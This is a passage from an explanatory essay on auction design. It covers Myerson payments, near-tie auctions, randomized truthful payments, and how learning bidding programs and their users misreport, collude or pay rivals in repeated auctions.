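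The farmers also had less to predict under paid-as-bid than most bidders do. The website showed them throughout the auction whether their bid was currently winning, and they could change it as often as they liked. A uniform price might make more difference in a sealed auction, where bidders get no such feedback.

Neither the farm scheme nor the timber and Treasury sales used a Myerson payment that takes an integral to calculate. A uniform price is about as easy to explain as paid-as-bid, and a rising price is easy to follow. The studies therefore can't show how many producers would stay away from an auction whose payment they couldn't work out.

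### Maximum bids and reserved contracts

A buyer may need to set a maximum bid to control the cost of Myerson payments, but the maximum can also keep bidders away. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to take cropland out of production and sets a maximum bid for each parcel based on its estimated rental value. Hellerstein and colleagues point out that if the estimate is below an owner's true cost, the owner will not make an offer, however valuable the land is for wildlife or water quality.

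They tested alternatives to these maximum bids in laboratory experiments. One alternative, which ranked each bid relative to the estimated value of the land but didn't exclude high bids, reduced the buyer's costs by up to 18%. A buyer who uses Myerson payments could similarly set a generous maximum and pay somewhat more in return for more bidders.

Buyers can also reserve some contracts for the firms they want to attract. Garimidi and colleagues cite Jun Nakabayashi, who estimated that small businesses' participation in government procurement would fall by 40% if the government stopped setting aside part of its budget for them. Procurement would also become significantly more expensive, because the remaining firms would face less competition. The effect of set-asides on participation is much larger than the 10% increase in loggers at the sealed timber sales, and it doesn't depend on making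 the payment easier to understand.

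## Simpler truthful payments and software that bids

An auctioneer can get honest bids without requiring bidders to understand an integral. The auction can divide the work by a rule whose truthful payment has a short formula, or pay a random amount that equals the Myerson payment on average. Bidders can also let software bid for them, although they may have a reason to give it false information.

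### Shares that change in a few steps

When a bidder's share changes at only a few bid levels, the truthful payment is a short sum. In *Explicitly Simple Near-tie Auctions*, Meir and Colini-Baldeschi look for rules that let the auctioneer publish that sum in advance as a single formula. They study auctions in which the top bidder normally gets the whole item but must share it when other bids are close. A payment is explicitly simple if a bidder who knows their rank, and whether there was a near-tie, can calculate their price per unit as one fixed combination of the other bids.

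In their main example, the top bidder gets everything if their bid is more than twice the sum of the other two. Otherwise they get half, and the other two bidders get a quarter each. Suppose the bids are 3, 1 and 6. Twice the sum of the lower two is 8, so this is a near-tie and the bidder who offered 6 gets half. Their share would have changed with their bid as follows:

| Bid against rivals who bid 3 and 1 | Share |
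|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 3 | 1/4 |
| 3 to 8 | 1/2 |
| Above 8 | 1 |

If the top bidder had bid below 0.50, the rival who bid 3 would have won everything. The top bidder pays for each quarter at the bid below which they would have lost it, so they owe 1/4 × 0.50 + 1/4 × 3 = 7/8.

The threshold of 0.50 is half the higher rival bid, minus the lower rival bid. If the rivals had bid 3 and 2 instead, this calculation would give −0.50. Bids can't be negative, so the bidder would get a quarter of the item at any bid, and the Myerson payment for that quarter would be zero. This case requires a second formula. Meir and Colini-Baldeschi prove that one rank and one outcome can require as many formulas as there are bidders.

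They keep a single formula by using the negative threshold unchanged. The bidder then pays 1/4 × −0.50 for the first quarter, so they receive 1/8. The auction is still truthful because this sum depends only on the rivals' bids, which Myerson's lemma allows. But somebody who bids nothing now gets a quarter of the item and 1/8 in cash. On a blockchain, where anyone can open an account, this would attract people with no interest in the item.

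Meir and Colini-Baldeschi prove that, with one exception, if three or more bidders can share the item, a near-tie auction that is truthful, explicitly simple and safe for honest bidders must sometimes pay a bidder. The exception has exactly three bidders and a particular cutoff for a near-tie. In the example, the top bidder would have to take everything whenever their bid exceeded the sum of the other two bids, instead of twice that sum. The lowest threshold would then be the higher rival bid minus the lower one, which is never negative.

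With two bidders, the Myerson payment always has a simple explicit formula, and the idea carries over to procurement. Suppose a buyer gives the lower bidder three quarters of the work and the higher bidder a quarter, but gives the lower bidder all of it if the higher bid is more than three times the lower. The truthful payment is 1.25 times the rival's bid for three quarters of the work and 0.75 times the rival's bid for a quarter. If the bidders' costs are 1 and 2, the buyer pays them 2.50 and 0.75, or 3.25 in total. To get the same split from the alpha-proportional rule, the buyer would need an alpha of about 1.58, and the Myerson payments would total about 5.74, because that rule gives some work even to very high bidders.

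The buyer could also explain this auction as a menu. If one producer bids 2, the other's menu is all the work for 2.67, three quarters for 2.50 or a quarter for 1.50. A producer with a cost of 1 would make a profit of 1.67, 1.75 or 1.25, and an honest bid gets them the best of the three. In the matching experiment, a description of this kind helped people see that honesty was best.

In return, the buyer must accept crude shares. Costs of 1 and 1.01 lead to the same split as costs of 1 and 2.90, and the social cost can reach 1.5 times the minimum. As with most Myerson payments, producers also need to know the rival's bid to check their own payments.

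### A random payment that is right on average

A buyer who wants smooth shares can replace the integral with a random draw. In the running example, with an alpha of 3 and a maximum bid of 4, the producer with a cost of 1 is owed a premium equal to the area under the share curve between 1 and 4, which is 1.21. The buyer could instead draw a random bid from that range, work out the share the producer would have got with it, and pay a premium of three times that share, since the range is 3 wide. The premium could be anywhere from 0.33 to 2.67, but would average 1.21.

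This method runs the allocation rule once to divide the work and again to price each bidder. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, found a way to do everything in one run. For a sale, their procedure is:

1. Choose a small probability μ. Keep each bid as it is with probability 1 − μ, and otherwise lower it at random.
2. Run the allocation rule once on these bids, and give the bidders the resulting shares.
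3. Charge each bidder their original bid times their share. If the auction lowered their bid, also give them a rebate equal to that charge divided by μ.

Suppose the highest bid wins, μ is 0.1, and a bidder with a value of 10 bids honestly against a rival bid that stays at 6:

| Outcome | Probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| The bid stays at 10, and the bidder wins and pays 10 | 90% | 0 |
| The auction lowers the bid but it still wins, so the bidder pays 10 and gets a rebate of 100 | 3.7% | 100 |
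| The auction lowers the bid below 6, and the bidder loses | 6.3% | 0 |

The average profit is 3.69, compared with 4 in an ordinary second-price auction.

The auction needs to run only once because its outcome provides the sample used to calculate the rebate. In a sale, an honest bidder's profit under the Myerson payment is the area under the share curve up to their bid. When the auction randomly lowers the bid, the share won gives the height of the curve at a random point in that range. The auction lowers the bid in only a fraction μ of cases, so it divides the rebate by μ to compensate.

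There is one complication. Lowering some bids changes the average share that each bid wins, so the payment has to match the area under the changed curve. Babaioff and colleagues therefore treat a lowered bid as if the bidder had submitted it. The auction draws it evenly from between zero and the original bid, then lowers it again with probability μ, and so on. A bid lowered to *t* then wins the same share on average, *y*(*t*), as an original bid of *t* would have won in this auction. For a bid of *b*,

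average rebate = μ × (1/μ) × *b* × (average of *y*(*t*) for *t* from 0 to *b*) = ∫ *y*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to *b*

which is exactly what the truthful payment requires. The auction can also skip the repeated draws and multiply the bid once by *u*^(1/(1−μ)), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. In procurement, it raises bids instead of lowering them, and pays a bonus instead of a rebate.

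The method helps most when the auction can't be run again. An advertising auction may have to estimate click rates as it runs, and nobody can observe how many clicks an advertisement would have received if it had appeared more often. Babaioff and colleagues measure the loss compared with always showing the best advertisement. Over *T* rounds, it grows at least as fast as *T*^(2/3) for truthful auctions without random draws, but only about as fast as *T*^(1/2) for theirs. For a million rounds, that is 10,000 against 1,000, before constant factors. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2010) gives the example of a data network, where nobody can measure how long a message would have taken on a route it didn't use. The banner auction that needed 525 pictures to price one advertiser could in principle use only the pictures from its normal run, as long as higher bids raise an advertiser's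 average score.

But individual payments vary widely. A smaller μ changes the outcome less often but makes the rebates larger. If μ is 0.01, the bidder in the example makes 3.97 on average, but that comes from a 0.4% chance of making 1,000. Honest bidders don't lose money in any draw, but the seller can pay out far more than it takes in. Wilkens and Sivan prove that no other one-run method offers a better trade-off in the worst case.

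The payment is also harder to explain than the integral it replaces. Bidders usually pay what they bid, as in a first-price auction, and the only reason not to shade their bids is a rare rebate. Those who ignore the rebate, or prefer a smaller but safer profit, will shade. Bidders would also struggle to notice if the seller never paid rebates. With μ at 0.01, an honest seller would have about a two-thirds chance of paying this bidder no rebate in 100 auctions. So the seller would have to make the random draws public or prove with cryptography that they were fair.

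### Programs that learn what to bid

Many advertisers already tell a program what an advertisement is worth to them and let it bid in thousands of auctions. Such a program could learn how far below that value to bid in a paid-as-bid auction, which people find hard. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, asked whether users should tell these programs their true values.

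Regret is the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single bid in every round. Suppose a program bids 5 in three first-price auctions for items worth 10, and the rival bids 3, 6 and 3. It wins twice and earns 10. Bidding just over 3 every time would have earned about 14, so its regret is about 4. A program is regret-minimising if its average regret per round approaches zero over time. One common method, multiplicative weights, starts by making every bid equally likely and after each round gives more weight to bids that would have earned more.

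When two of these programs compete in repeated second-price auctions, with reported values of 1 and 0.50, the program with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.50. All such bids win at the same price, so none earns more than another. The other program then loses whatever it bids up to 0.50. Since all these bids earn zero, it never learns to bid its full value and continues to make many low bids. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.50.

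Users can exploit this. A user with a value of 0.40 who reports it honestly will lose to a rival who reports 0.50. If the user reports 1 instead, their program wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy in any single auction, but over a long series a user's report also affects what the rival's program learns.

First-price auctions avoid this problem. The winning program keeps trying lower bids because they would earn more. When it bids well below 0.50, the other program can win at a profit, so it learns to bid higher. The winning program ends up paying about 0.50. The user who reports the higher value therefore wins and pays roughly the lower reported value, as in a second-price auction. This makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, apart from a loss that vanishes over time.

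Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that users often have a reason to lie to their learning programs outside auctions too. In their example, two firms each have a cost of 0.50 per unit and sell at a price of 1 minus their combined output. If both report their costs honestly, each makes a profit of 0.028. If only one firm reports a cost of 0.375 to its program, that program produces more, the rival's program responds by producing less, and the lying firm's profit rises to 0.031. But if both firms lie, each ends up reporting 0.40 and making only 0.020.

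### When the reversal holds

The auction results assume that there are two bidders, that their values never change, and that their programs never bid above the reported value. The first-price result also assumes that the programs rarely repeat bids that have done badly so far, and that their bidding settles into a stable pattern.

Low regret alone would not be enough. Suppose both bidders have a value of 1 and their programs always match each other's bids, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. They split the wins at an average price of about 0.46, and neither could have earned more with any fixed bid. Kolumbus and Nisan point out that somebody could design regret-minimising programs to do this.

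Learning programs do bid honestly in second-price auctions under other conditions. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that they do so after an initial period of exploration if bidders' values change at random. A program that sometimes has the highest value wins often enough to learn that honest bidding is its best strategy. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies fixed values and finds that the losing program keeps bidding too low if the winner's program learns at least as fast. In a second-price auction, the losing program comes to bid its true value if it learns faster. The paper also cites experiments in which programs using Q-learning, a different learning method, colluded in first-price auctions and bid honestly in second-price ones.

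The failure occurs in truthful auctions without random outcomes because the loser gets no useful feedback. Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding a little randomness, so that a truthful bid earns strictly more than any other. Both programs then learn to bid truthfully.

The first-price result doesn't extend to divided goods. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a sale of two advertising slots, one with twice as many clicks as the other, in which bidders pay their own bid per click. This is paid-as-bid with shares of 2/3 and 1/3. When two users both have a value of 1, one does best by exaggerating that value as much as possible and the other by reporting about 0.54. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both report their true values.

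Whether users do best by reporting honestly also depends on how the program uses their reports. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most a user can gain by lying is what the program would earn from the best bid it could make after any report, minus what it earns from its bid after an honest report. If the program submits the reported cost or value as its bid, the user is in effect bidding directly, so honesty is best in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one, the opposite of what happens with learning programs.

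Many advertising programs try to win as much value as possible within a budget or a target cost per sale, rather than maximise profit. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) shows that advertisers may gain by misreporting these limits in both first-price and second-price auctions. In one second-price example, an advertiser who honestly reports a budget of 20 may win two searches worth 42.1. Reporting a budget of 10 moves the programs to a different equilibrium, in which the advertiser wins three searches worth 72.1.

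Honest reporting is optimal in their first-price model if each program has to bid the same multiple of value on every search. But other ways of bidding are more profitable, so advertisers might split their campaigns to get around this restriction. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) uses two weaker tests, one comparing only the worst outcomes of honesty and lying, and the other only the best. With two advertisers who have cost targets, the second-price auction passes both tests if each program bids the same multiple of value on every search.

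### Programs that pay each other

Programs could also pay their rivals to bid less. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user set rules for such payments before the auctions begin. They find that users have a reason to pay under both formats.

In a second-price auction, the user who values the item most can have their program pay the other users a tiny amount whenever they bid zero. The others would lose anyway, so their programs learn to bid zero, and the seller's revenue falls to almost nothing.

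Bribing a rival costs more in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction, because the rival could easily outbid a winner who bids very little. With values of 1 and 0.50, the user with the higher value does best by paying the other user 0.25 each time the other's program bids zero. The higher-value user's profit rises from 0.50 to 0.56 per auction, and the other user's rises from zero to 0.25. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium with such payments leaves both users better off and the seller worse off. Paid-as-bid therefore protects the seller only slightly better than a second-price auction does.

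### How far software replaces an easy rule

Software can calculate a Myerson payment, or use past bids to estimate how far to shade a bid under paid-as-bid. This weakens both the argument that paid-as-bid is easier for people to follow and the argument that Myerson payments spare them from guessing. But users still have to decide what to tell the software and whether to trust whoever supplies it. Dube notes that a program run by the auction platform may serve the platform's interests instead of the user's.

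Learning also takes many rounds. Kolumbus and Nisan measured the gains from misreporting over 50,000 auctions, while a construction firm may bid for only a few similar contracts a year. Under paid-as-bid, a program bidding on a one-off job would need another source of information about rivals, which it wouldn't need under a truthful rule.

When several producers share the work, paid-as-bid gives them a strong reason to misreport their costs to their bidding programs. Suppose the programs in the running example settle on the equilibrium bids for whatever costs the producers report. With honest reports and an alpha of 3, the cheaper producer earns 1.94. If that producer reports a cost of 2 instead of 1, the rival's program raises its bid from 4.83 to 6 and the producer earns 2.50. Reporting a cost of 3 earns about 3.1. Each exaggeration leads the rival's program to bid higher too, so without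 a maximum bid the producer would want to exaggerate without limit.

Myerson payments under the alpha-proportional rule should work better with learning programs than a second-price auction does. Every bid wins some work, so every program gets feedback, and an honest bid earns strictly more than any other. Aggarwal and colleagues' proof covers sales to two bidders, but the same reasoning should apply here. Each program would learn to bid its user's reported cost whatever the rivals did, so a producer couldn't gain by misleading a rival's program. The programs might learn slowly, because small bidding errors reduce profit only slightly under Myerson payments. Side payments between programs could still undermine the auction.
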